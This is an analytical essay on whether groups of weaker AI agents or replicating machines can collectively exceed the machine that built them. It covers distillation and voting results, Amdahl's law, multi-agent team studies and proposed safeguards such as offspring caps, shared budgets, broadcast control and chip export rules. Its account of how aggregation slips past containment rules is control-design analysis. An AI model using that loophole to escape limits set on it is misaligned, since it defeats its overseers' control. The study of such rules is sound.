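A September 2026 paper from Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, compared teams of agents with individual agents. Understanding AI reports that the teams scored higher on certain benchmarks, even when the individuals had plenty of time and resources, and that a team completed one task that no individual agent did. Teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress.

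OpenAI's agents were mostly copies of one very strong model. A builder that followed the falling-level rule would have to attempt the same problem with weaker machines. If Brown is right that the model's strength mattered more than the number of agents, the builder would lose much more by using a weaker model than it could gain by running 10,000 copies of it.

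## Does the builder still lose when it has the same resources?

Groups of weaker models have matched or beaten stronger ones in several experiments, but the stronger model had not built the weaker ones, and the groups usually used more computation. One published case comes closer to the falling-level rule. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company DeepSeek trained six weaker models on answers from a strong one, R1.

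### A teacher and its students

Engineers call this kind of training distillation. A strong model, the teacher, writes out its reasoning and answers to many questions, and a weaker model, the student, learns to write similar text. R1 supplied 800,000 examples. The six students started as Qwen and Llama models, which other companies had already trained. After distillation, all six scored below R1 on each of the five benchmarks the paper reports for them.

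On one benchmark, the AIME 2024 mathematics test, DeepSeek also had each student answer every problem 64 times and submit its most common answer.

| Model | One attempt | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Student, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 52.7% |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 83.3% |
| Student, 8 billion | 50.4% | 80.0% |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 80.0% |
| Student, 32 billion | 72.6% | 83.3% |
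| Student, 70 billion | 70.0% | 86.7% |
| R1 (the teacher) | 79.8% | 86.7% |

By voting over 64 attempts, the student with 7 billion parameters scored 83.3 per cent, compared with 79.8 per cent for a single attempt by its teacher, R1. The test has only 30 problems, so the student solved 25 and R1 averaged 23.9, a lead of about one problem, which could easily be luck. The student with 14 billion parameters was much better than the smaller one on single attempts, yet it solved one problem fewer by voting.

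This meets four of the five conditions for a decisive test. The students are weaker than R1, they had no help during the test, both sides faced the same problems, and the paper states how many answers the students gave. It only partly meets the fifth, that the builder made the members, because R1 wrote the lessons but people chose the starting models and ran the training.

R1 still contributed a lot to the students' performance. DeepSeek trained a similar model with 32 billion parameters by trial and error, without R1's answers. With 64 votes each, that model scored 60.0 per cent and the student of the same size scored 83.3 per cent.

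### When the teacher votes too

R1 can also answer each problem many times and take the most common answer, which raises its score from 79.8 to 86.7 per cent (26 problems). The paper doesn't state how many answers this took. No student group beat that score, and only the largest student's group matched it. The group therefore beats its builder only if the builder is limited to one attempt.

A simple example suggests why. Suppose R1 solves a problem on 60 per cent of its attempts and a student solves it on 35 per cent, and neither gives any one wrong answer often. A single attempt by R1 fails 40 per cent of the time. A vote among 64 of the student's answers almost always succeeds, because the right answer is easily the most common one, but so does a vote among 64 of R1's answers.

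The students can beat R1's vote only if there are problems on which R1's most common answer is wrong and theirs is right. Training them to imitate R1 probably makes such problems rare, and students that imitated R1 perfectly could only tie with it.

Voting could also have raised R1's score only a little more on this test. In 64 attempts at each of the 30 problems, R1 found the right answer at least once for 27 of them (90 per cent), and voting picked the right answer for 26 of those.

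Each of the students' answers took less computation than one of R1's, so R1 would get fewer votes from the same amount. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them for each token, and the computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters in use. If all the answers are equally long, 64 from the 7-billion-parameter student therefore take about as much computation as 12 from R1. DeepSeek doesn't report R1's score with 12 votes, but the score of a related model, R1-Zero, rose from 77.9 to 86.7 per cent with 16. With the same amount of computation, R1 would probably have at least matched the student.

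The 70-billion-parameter student does worse in this comparison. It uses all its parameters for every token, so each token takes nearly twice as much computation as one of R1's. A builder gains little from making students that are weaker than itself and take more computation to run.

### How cheap do weaker machines have to be?

In a matched-budget comparison, the single machine and the group may spend the same amount of computation. If a perfect checker is available, there is an exact rule for who wins on a given problem. Suppose that the builder succeeds with probability P at a cost of C per attempt, and that each offspring succeeds with probability p at a cost of c. With a budget of B, the builder makes B/C attempts and the group makes B/c. The builder fails every time with probability (1 − P)^(B/C), and the group with probability (1 − p)^(B/c). The group is ahead if its probability is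 the smaller one, which happens when

C / c > ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p).

The budget cancels out, so increasing it doesn't change which side is ahead. If the builder succeeds 80 per cent of the time and each offspring 10 per cent, the right-hand side is 15.3, so the group wins if each builder attempt uses more than 15.3 times the resources of an offspring attempt. If the builder succeeds 50 per cent of the time and each offspring 30 per cent, a ratio of about two is enough.

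The rule applies to one problem at a time. A benchmark may include problems that the offspring can't solve with any amount of resources, and an imperfect checker would reduce the best performance weak machines can reach more than it would for strong ones.

A group of weaker models can sometimes match a stronger model for less money. In Gao and colleagues' programming experiment, the Qwen3.8-27B group tied with Claude Fable 5 at about 78 per cent of the cost, and the GPT-5.6 Luna group tied with GPT-5.6 Terra at about 44 per cent. These results are the best evidence that weaker machines can match a stronger one on the same budget, if the budget is in dollars. Prices depend partly on what companies choose to charge, so the comparison might be different if it measured computation instead.

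### One agent for twelve hours, or two for six?

Most studies that match resources compare a single agent with a group of its own copies, so they can't show whether weaker machines beat a stronger one. They do isolate the effect of working together.

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) made the comparison on graph node classification, a machine-learning task in which a program labels the points of a network. Each side had 12 agent-hours (the number of agents multiplied by the hours each one worked).

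| How the 12 agent-hours were spent | Average score |
|---|---|
| One agent for 12 hours | 52.7 |
| A team of two for 6 hours | 57.4 |
| Two separate agents for 6 hours, keeping the better result | 57.6 |

The team beat the lone agent by 4.7 points, but two agents that never communicated did just as well. The gain therefore came from having a second attempt. An agent working alone scored 52.0 after six hours, and another six hours added only 0.7 points. However, the six-hour scores come from agents that had planned for 12 hours, and an agent with a six-hour limit might have paced itself differently.

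Teams may do better on larger budgets. At 120 agent-hours, the best of ten teams scored 75.5, compared with 71.4 for the best of 20 separate agents. But the study had only ten team runs, so 75.5 is the highest score from any of them. In a statistical model fitted to the same runs, the separate agents were slightly ahead, at 71.6 to 69.8.

*Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared a team of agents with a single agent on an equal number of calls to the model. "Frozen" means that the model's parameters stayed fixed while a trial-and-error search improved its instructions. A team calls the model once for each role, so it got fewer trial runs. The search raised the single agent's score by 0.097 and the team's by 0.112, a difference well within chance (p = 0.80). When the team got as many trial runs as the single agent, which took two to three times the computation,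 both scored 0.739.

The team did better in a third study, though the study matched elapsed time rather than computation. In *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026), agents searched for a set of routes with the lowest possible penalty, or "loss". The team and the lone agent had almost the same median search time. The team reached the target in all 20 runs and the lone agent in 16, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.11). The team's final loss was clearly lower, averaging 6.1 below the lone agent's 156. The best of three lone agents, chosen at each round, also reached the target in 16 of 20 runs, with a median search time of 256 seconds, compared with 448 for one lone agent.

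Teams that make larger gains often cost more to run. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) found that teams of four or five workers beat a lone agent at writing whole programs but cost substantially more. One kind of team also took 3.5 to 3.8 times as long. A lone agent with that much extra time and money might have closed the gap, particularly if it could start again and keep its best program.

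These results agree with Kim, Gu and colleagues' finding that using a team made almost no difference on average when computation was kept similar. Recursive self-aggregation, in which a model rewrites its own solutions, is a clear exception because it mostly beat voting among a similar number of answers. So cooperation can add something beyond extra attempts, but working as a group doesn't guarantee this benefit.

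### Amdahl's law

A group that does no better than its builder with the same resources may still finish sooner, and the computer architect Gene Amdahl worked out in the 1960s how much sooner.

Suppose one machine needs ten hours for a task, and nine of those hours are work that can be split equally among any number of machines. The remaining hour consists of steps that must happen one after another. Ten machines need 1 + 9/10 = 1.9 hours, so they are 5.3 times as fast as one. A hundred machines need 1.09 hours and a thousand need 1.009. The task always takes more than an hour, however many machines join, so the group can never be ten times as fast as one machine.

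In general, if f is the share of the work that machines can divide and n is the number of machines, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n).

As n grows, this approaches 1 / (1 − f). The limit is 10 if f is 90 per cent and 2 if f is 50 per cent.

The law assumes that every machine is equally fast, but a builder's offspring may be slower. If each works at a fraction v of the builder's speed, every part of the task takes 1/v times as long, and the group's speed relative to the builder is

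v / ((1 − f) + f/n).

This cannot exceed v / (1 − f), so the group can overtake the builder only if v is greater than 1 − f. The table gives the results for offspring that work at a fifth of the builder's speed.

| Share of the work that divides (f) | Limit for machines as fast as the builder | Limit for offspring at a fifth of its speed | Offspring needed to overtake the builder |
|---|---|---|---|
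| 50% | 2 times | 0.4 times | Impossible |
| 80% | 5 times | Level with the builder | Impossible |
| 90% | 10 times | 2 times | 10 |
| 99% | 100 times | 20 times | 6 |

For tasks like those in the first two rows, limiting each machine's speed also limits the group. A builder whose offspring are slow enough gains nothing by making more of them. The effect depends on the task as well as the machines, though, and some tasks can be split almost completely into independent parts. Anthropic gives the example of searching software for security flaws, where each agent can examine a different program. It reports using this approach and considers such problems particularly suitable for simple swarms, which are large groups of agents working in parallel.

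Amdahl's law also applies to a task of fixed size, whereas people with more machines often take on bigger tasks. A later formula, Gustafson's law, allows for this. Suppose the steps that can't be shared still take an hour, but there is enough other work to keep a hundred machines busy for nine hours each. Together they do 901 hours' worth of work in ten hours, which makes them about 90 times as fast as one machine. Even if each worked at a tenth of the builder's speed, they would finish in 100 hours, while the builder would take 901. The same slow machines could never have overtaken the builder on the original ten-hour task.

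### Teams of language models fall short of the limit

Amdahl's law leaves out the overhead of coordination. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* measured this overhead by comparing teams of one to five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. The teams wrote a library of mathematical functions, analysed data and drew a picture with code. Each project had 20 parts, and the researchers varied how many depended on others.

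In the first experiment, the researchers assigned the parts in advance. For the projects that divided most easily, they set f, the share of the work that could be done in parallel, at 90 per cent. By Amdahl's law, five agents could be at most 3.6 times as fast as one on these projects. The limit was 1.7 times on the mixed projects and 1.2 on those where most parts had to be done in sequence. The teams' speed-ups followed the same order, but on the projects that divided most easily they were significantly below the limit, except for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no clear shortfall.

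In the second experiment, the agents had to decide among themselves who did what. The results were much worse:

| Median result | Parts assigned in advance | Agents chose their own parts |
|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with one agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| Failed tests during the work | 4 | 19 |

A typical team that organised itself was therefore slower than one agent working alone. Agents edited the same file at the same time, overwrote each other's finished work, or started work that relied on parts that didn't exist yet. They also spent whole rounds exchanging messages without completing anything. If every agent can message every other, five agents have ten possible pairs to coordinate, and a thousand have 499,500. If a leader handles all the messages, the number of links grows only in proportion to the size of the group.

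The disadvantage of fixed assignments was that a slow agent held up the rest. Without them, faster agents could pick up unfinished parts, so the slowest agent took 1.42 seconds longer per round than the average, compared with 2.64 seconds longer under fixed assignments.

The teams also used far more computation. On the projects whose parts depended most on each other, teams with fixed assignments used on average 5.83 times as many tokens as a lone agent and were only 1.13 times as fast. With the lone agent's token budget, such a team would have had to stop long before it finished. Larger self-organised teams used more tokens than smaller ones but weren't faster.

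These teams were small, and agents may get better at organising themselves. One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm* describes a change of view, from expecting that people would need to design groups of agents as carefully as they build companies to thinking that models can learn to organise work too.

Adding members can also make a group's answers worse. Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?* reports on a study from NTT Research and Harvard University in which each agent saw part of a national flag and the group had to agree on the country. Groups of sixteen did best. Smaller groups didn't gather enough evidence, while larger ones split into camps whose members confirmed one another's guesses. The best number would presumably differ for another task.

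### Do more agents add ability or only speed?

Ramez Naam, a futurist, argues in a 2026 post on the blog Noahpinion that parallel agents are more useful for speed than for solving harder problems. He is responding to predictions that millions of AI researchers running at once could improve AI at a runaway pace. One model behind such predictions assumes that twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. Another assumes that doubling the research effort makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast.

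Naam thinks the returns are much lower. He compares several ways output could grow with input. If output grows as the input raised to the power 0.5, doubling output takes four times the input. At a power of 0.2 it takes 32 times, and at 0.1 it takes 1,024 times. Logarithmic growth is slower still in the long run, because each tenfold increase in input adds the same amount of output. He concludes that the clearest evidence from larger teams points to logarithmic returns or worse on hard problems, though he acknowledges having less data than he would like.

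One of Naam's figures comes from OpenAI, where token use per researcher grew 124-fold while the number of experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. If this followed a power law, the exponent would be about 0.1, and doubling the number of experiments would take over a thousand times as many tokens. This is weak evidence about groups, because tokens aren't the same as agents, many of the tokens may have gone to work other than experiments, and a shortage of chips could have limited the experiments.

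According to Understanding AI, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5 found that most of the benefit of using more agents came from going from one to ten. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time, so the extra agents mostly made the work faster on those tasks.

Economists express this trade-off with a number, λ, that measures how well work divides. A group of n workers does as much as n^λ workers would with no interference, so λ is 1 when there is none. Understanding AI reports that Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is similar to economists' estimates for people. At 0.5, a hundred agents finish in a tenth of the time one agent would take but use ten times as many agent-hours. At 0.7, they finish in about a twenty-fifth of the time and use about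 four times as many.

The same formula gives the number of offspring needed to overtake their builder. If the builder does ten times as much work per hour as each of its offspring, more than ten offspring would overtake it with perfect division of labour. At a λ of 0.7 it would take 27, and at 0.5 more than a hundred. Unlike Amdahl's law, this formula puts no limit on the group's output, so a large enough group always overtakes the builder. The formula assumes that each machine can do some useful part of the work.

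Supporters of swarms see them as a new way to turn computation into better results. *Agents Running in Parallel Get There Faster* describes parallel agents as an important new direction for scaling up AI, after larger training sets, more computation in training and more computation for each answer. In the study from Microsoft Research and Berkeley, a team completed a task that no lone agent finished, which suggests that groups can sometimes do more than save time.

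When time is short, speed can also determine what a group can do. OpenAI's run on the Navier–Stokes problem used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours, or 880,000 agent-hours. One agent would need about 100 years to work that long. If Ord's range applied to this run, a single agent might need only one to six years because it would avoid duplicated effort, but that is still far longer than 88 hours. Understanding AI makes a similar point about AI research. Faster experiments don't make the agents running them more capable, but they can lead to a more capable successor sooner.

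Naam's argument is about whether improvement can sustain itself, which would require gains to continue as the number of agents grows. The aggregation loophole requires much less, because if the offspring are only slightly weaker than their builder, the gain from the first ten could be enough to beat a single attempt by the builder. If the builder may spend the same total computation on its own attempts, the ten can win only if they use less computation per attempt, are better organised, or differ enough from the builder to solve problems it keeps getting wrong.

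## Could the rule be rewritten to cover groups?

The falling-level rule misses groups because it compares each machine only with its builder. To close the loophole, a rule would have to restrict the offspring as a group or restrict what they do together. There are five fairly obvious ways to do this:

1. Limit how many offspring a machine may have.
2. Make all the offspring share one budget, no larger than the builder's own.
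3. Test the offspring together, as if they were one machine.
4. Restrict communication between them.
5. Require anything that several machines build together to rank below the weakest of them.

### A limit on numbers

A cap of, say, two offspring per machine would stop a builder from making a million machines just below its own level. But it would do little to limit the size of the whole family. If each machine builds two offspring, a builder at level 10 can have 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 descendants.

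Even if each machine can build only one offspring, a builder's descendants can together exceed it. If a machine's strength equals its level and strengths add up, a builder at level 10 makes a machine at level 9, which makes one at level 8, and so on down to level 1. The descendants have a total strength of 9 + 8 + … + 1 = 45, four and a half times the builder's. On these assumptions, a cap of one offspring per machine works only for builders at level 3 or below.

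A cap on the whole family would avoid this, but the safe number depends on the task. A majority vote of five independent machines that are each right 70 per cent of the time is more accurate than a builder that is right 80 per cent of the time. In Peng and colleagues' forecasting experiment, some pairs of weaker models beat the strongest one. A cap also doesn't limit how often each machine tries. Without a deadline, one offspring that makes 16 attempts is as good as 16 that make one each.

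Any cap needs a counter that survives copying. Freitas and Merkle warn that a random change could disable the part of a replicator that keeps it under control, leaving all its descendants uncontrolled. They recommend spreading the controls over many parts, so that a daughter machine built without them doesn't work at all. In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, Ellery and Eiben suggest protecting such a counter the way spacecraft protect critical functions, with several copies and a majority vote. Their counter would limit generations, but one that limited offspring would need the same protection.

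Designers could also limit how long machines last. The Foresight Institute's guidelines on molecular nanotechnology, which Freitas and Merkle helped draft, recommend programming termination dates into devices. If a builder makes ten machines a day and each stops after 30 days, no more than 300 will be running at once. A fixed lifespan limits the size of the group only if the rate of building is also limited.

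A cap low enough to rule out a stronger group would allow only a handful of machines, which would remove most of the benefit of replication.

### A shared budget

Suppose that a builder has R units of computing power, and the rule lets its offspring have at most R units between them. If their shares are r₁, r₂, …, rₙ, then

r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ ≤ R.

An offspring that builds machines of its own must supply them from its own share, so the builder's descendants, however many there are, never hold more than R units together. This closes the loophole for summed resources.

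The budget has to limit how fast the group uses resources as well as how much it uses in total. If it set only a total of 100 machine-hours, 100 offspring could use it up in one hour, while the builder would need 100 hours.

Limiting a group to any fixed fraction of its builder's budget would still let it beat the builder on some tasks. With a perfect checker, 16 independent offspring that each succeed 10 per cent of the time beat one attempt by a builder that succeeds 80 per cent of the time. If the builder's attempt uses 100 units and each offspring's uses 5, a budget of 100 units allows 20 offspring, which is enough. A budget of 75 units allows 15, which is one too few. But if each offspring's attempt used only 1 unit, 16 of them would beat the builder with 16 units.

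For physical machines, whoever controls a scarce material can enforce a budget. Ellery and Eiben's lunar replicators would need sodium and chlorine from Earth, and tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium from a central supply on the Moon, to make parts such as the magnets for their motors. These supplies are meant as kill switches, but the supplier could also ration them. Ellery and Eiben point out that central supply hubs become bottlenecks as the population grows, and that withholding sodium and chlorine wouldn't work on Mars. Cutting off materials also stops only the building of new machines, so an existing group could keep working until its machines wore out.

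A family of machines that can never control more resources than one builder would be poorly suited to industrialising the Moon. This limit is much less of a drawback for software, where a company can give an agent a fixed amount of computation and let it delegate freely. This repair is probably the easiest of the five to apply to AI systems, provided the company can measure everything the agents use.

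### Testing the offspring as one machine

A group test would measure joint performance directly. Before switching on a new machine, someone would run it on a set of tasks alongside the other machines its builder has made. If the group scored higher than the builder, the new machine would stay off.

However, a group's score depends on how it is organised. In Gao and colleagues' programming test, Qwen3.8-27B did far better when a copy of the model managed the work than it did in single calls. A tester who tried only single calls would have passed a group that could match Claude Fable 5. Applying the rule requires knowing the best a group could do, but a test shows only that it can do at least as well as it did in that test.

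The whole group may not be the strongest combination either. In the experiment where agents had to identify a flag, groups of sixteen did better than larger ones. If the offspring all differ, even twenty of them can form too many groups for a tester to try. If the twenty are identical, only group size matters, so twenty tests are enough.

A tester would also have to assemble the offspring and organise them as well as possible to find out whether they can exceed their builder. If they did exceed it, the tester would already have created the group that the rule was supposed to prevent, though perhaps in a sealed laboratory.

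### Offspring of different builders

The group might also form later, from different builders' machines. Freitas and Merkle quote Philip K. Dick's 1955 story "Autofac", in which each automatic factory keeps to its own area but "the network itself is unbounded". Similarly, a cap, a budget or a group test that applies to one builder's offspring doesn't cover a group drawn from several builders.

Suppose ten builders have 100 units of resources each, and each makes offspring with a total of 90 units. If all the offspring join forces, they have 900 units, nine times as many as any one builder. They still have less than the ten builders combined, because budgets add up. Test scores don't add up this way, so two groups can each score below their own builder and still do better together than both builders if their members work well together.

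A regulator could require a new test whenever groups might combine, but there would soon be too many possible combinations to test. Somebody would also have to keep a register of every machine and its builder. A group that had broken no rule could become illegal because a stranger in another country had built something that worked well with it.

### Restricting communication

A ban on messages between the offspring would stop them from debating, sharing notes or dividing up a task as they work. It would remove the advantage that Jha and colleagues' models gained from reporting to one another in the maze.

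Blocking messages between members would not affect methods that don't need them. Repeated sampling and majority voting work even when the machines have no information about one another, as long as something outside the group collects their answers. A thousand bricklaying robots can each build a separate wall without communicating. Machines can also coordinate through their surroundings, as when one robot finds a half-built wall and continues it, so blocking radio signals might not be enough to prevent coordination.

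Ellery and Eiben propose a one-way version, in which replicators can receive messages but can't transmit to one another. They want to deny the machines "extended computing resources", which is close to the worry behind the aggregation loophole. But they list the measure without working out how it would operate or what the machines could still do. It could cause considerable problems, because robots that share a building site need to avoid collisions and report faults.

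### Central factories and broadcast instructions

Ellery and Eiben combine receive-only communication with five other safeguards, modelling the scheme on a navy's layered air defences. The other five are centralised manufacturing, the two supply switches, neural networks that can't learn after they leave the factory, and error-correcting codes that prevent mutation. Ellery and Eiben describe the supply switches and the codes as the scheme's backbone.

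In centralised manufacturing, only one facility builds robots, and the robots can't build any themselves. Ellery and Eiben compare this to EvoSphere, Eiben's plan for robots that evolve. The robots could combine their designs freely, but a single "birth clinic" would build them all. People could shut the clinic down, though robots already built would continue to operate.

A central factory could easily enforce a cap or a budget, because it would have an exact count of the machines it had made. Centralizing production wouldn't be enough to close the loophole, since the factory could still build a million weak machines that were very capable together. Ellery and Eiben reject the idea as impractical because it gives up the exponential growth that makes replicators worth having.

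In von Neumann's design, each machine carries a full description of itself. In the "broadcast architecture", a central computer keeps the plans and sends instructions to many simple constructors, which carry them out as they arrive. Freitas and Merkle compare this to a living cell, where the nucleus sends chemical instructions to as many as ten million ribosomes, the structures that make proteins. They call the arrangement "inherently safe" because the constructors can't function on their own, so replication stops if the signal stops.

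Robot combat competitions use a similar safeguard. The rules of the televised contest BattleBots, which Freitas and Merkle quote, require a robot to cut power to its wheels and weapons within one second of losing its radio signal.

Broadcast control is a good safeguard against runaway replication. Freitas and Merkle argue that it almost eliminates the chance of replication outside a highly artificial setting. But it does little to limit what a group can do. The central computer can organise and direct a million simple machines at once, so the group may be far more capable than the machine that built its members. The people who run the transmitter can stop the group, so safety depends on who controls the transmitter.

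That control also weakens with distance. Each instruction would take more than four years to reach a replicator at the nearest star, so broadcast control would not suit machines sent to explore the galaxy.

### Below the weakest maker

The original rule doesn't explain what happens when several machines build something together. The strictest sensible answer is that the product must rank below every machine that helped to make it. If the makers have levels L₁, L₂, …, Lₖ, then

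level of the product ≤ min(L₁, L₂, …, Lₖ) − 1.

With a single maker, this is the original rule. The following proof shows that levels fall along every line of descent, even when machines have several parents:

1. Take any line of machines x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, in which each machine helped to build the next.
2. Since xᵢ is one of the makers of xᵢ₊₁, the lowest level among those makers is no higher than the level of xᵢ.
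3. The level of xᵢ₊₁ is therefore at least one below the level of xᵢ.
4. After k generations, the level is at most that of x₀ minus k. Levels can't go below zero, so k can't exceed the level of x₀.

This repair works whichever parent one follows at each step, and whether or not the parents come from the same family. It therefore still works for machines from different builders. It only needs every machine to know the levels of the machines it is working with, not a worldwide register.

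Ranking the product below the *strongest* maker would not be enough. If Q is at level 5 and builds R at level 4, Q and R could then build S at level 4, Q and S could build T at level 4, and so on, so the line R, S, T would stay at level 4 for as long as Q lasted. If the product must instead rank below the weakest maker, S can be at level 3 at most, T at level 2, and the line soon ends.

The same condition rules out a pair of machines that can build nothing separately but can rebuild themselves together, because each would have to rank below itself. It also rules out two parents building a child stronger than either of them, which Alexander's theorem leaves possible if the parents withhold information from each other.

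However, under this condition even a minor helper can greatly lower the level allowed for the product. If a machine at level 5 lets a machine at level 1 tighten a few bolts, the product must be at level 0. Builders would want a narrower definition of "maker" that left out minor helpers, but it would be easy to abuse. Machines at level 1 could do all the work while a machine at level 5 pressed the start button and counted as the only maker, and the product could then be at level 4.

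More importantly, the repair doesn't affect a group that builds nothing. A builder at level 3 can still make a million machines at level 2. If those machines only solve mathematics problems or guard gates, they never make a joint product for the rule to restrict. "Product" could be defined to include proofs, programs and walls, but then someone would have to rank a wall on the same scale as a robot. The rule would also forbid useful teamwork, since teams usually exist to produce something their weakest member could not.

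The weakest-maker condition repairs the argument about depth but leaves the aggregation loophole open. Ellery and Eiben, discussing whether designers could steer a machine's learning and evolution, argue that partial control is more dangerous than none because it creates an illusion of control. People could easily assume that the weakest-maker condition also limits groups, which would put them in much the same position.

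### How export controls count chips

Governments have already written rules for weak devices that become powerful in combination. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced computer chips to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which covered chips, computers that contain them, and items for use in supercomputers.

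The 2022 rule restricted chips based partly on their performance and partly on how fast they could exchange data with other chips. A year later, the bureau replaced the data exchange test with one for "performance density". According to Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule*, the new test is meant to stop buyers from getting around the limit by "simply purchasing a larger number" of smaller chips. An official quoted by Export Compliance Daily described the same workaround as stringing chips together to achieve similar performance.

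Performance density is a chip's performance divided by its area. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect that November, uses a "total processing performance" of 4,800 as one of its thresholds. If a designer splits a chip that scores 4,800 into two equal halves, each scores 2,400, which is below the threshold. But each half also has half the area, so its density is unchanged. If the original chip was dense enough to fail the new density test, both halves can fail it too.

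This is a clever way to deal with groups without counting them. The test still applies to one chip at a time, but it measures a property that doesn't change when someone divides the chip. This makes combining weaker chips harder, but buyers can still combine low-density chips if they accept using more silicon and power. It also doesn't stop a country from combining chips it makes itself, as China's Huawei does in its CloudMatrix system.

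The 2023 rule also deals with groups that form in different places. A company based in China could have set up data centres in other countries and bought chips there. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore requires a licence for exports to almost any country if the buyer, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. A rule for builders could similarly depend on who controls the machines rather than which machine made them.

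International controls on computers cover groups more directly. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries on exports of weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) records that the arrangement's members agreed in December 2005 to rate computers by "adjusted peak performance", a weighted sum of the speeds of a computer's processors. National lists based on the agreement restrict computers above a certain total. They also restrict electronic assemblies specially designed to combine processors into a total above the limit, so a supplier can't avoid the control by shipping a powerful computer as a set of such assemblies.

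These controls are still in use, but their limits keep changing. One older list set the limit for computers at 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second, and a later one set it at 29 trillion. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* include changes that members agreed to in December 2025. In 2025 the Hong Kong government also amended the list that its Trade and Industry Department publishes, and that list still uses adjusted peak performance.

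Both sets of controls measure resources, not what a group of processors achieves on a task. That works fairly well for chips, because engineers can predict roughly how much computation a given number of them will supply. It would work less well for AI agents, because the same models can help or hinder one another depending on who organises them.

The comparison with self-replicating machines fails in other ways too. Export controls use fixed limits, whereas the falling-level rule compares each machine with its builder. Chips don't build more chips, so a regulator never has to trace which chip built which. The controls also apply to companies that sell goods across borders and keep records of their sales, which gives officials somewhere to intervene.

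Officials also have time to act. For some less powerful chips, an exporter to China could notify the bureau instead of applying for a licence, and the bureau then had 25 days to review the sale. In that time, one copy of a program that doubled its numbers every day would become more than 33 million.
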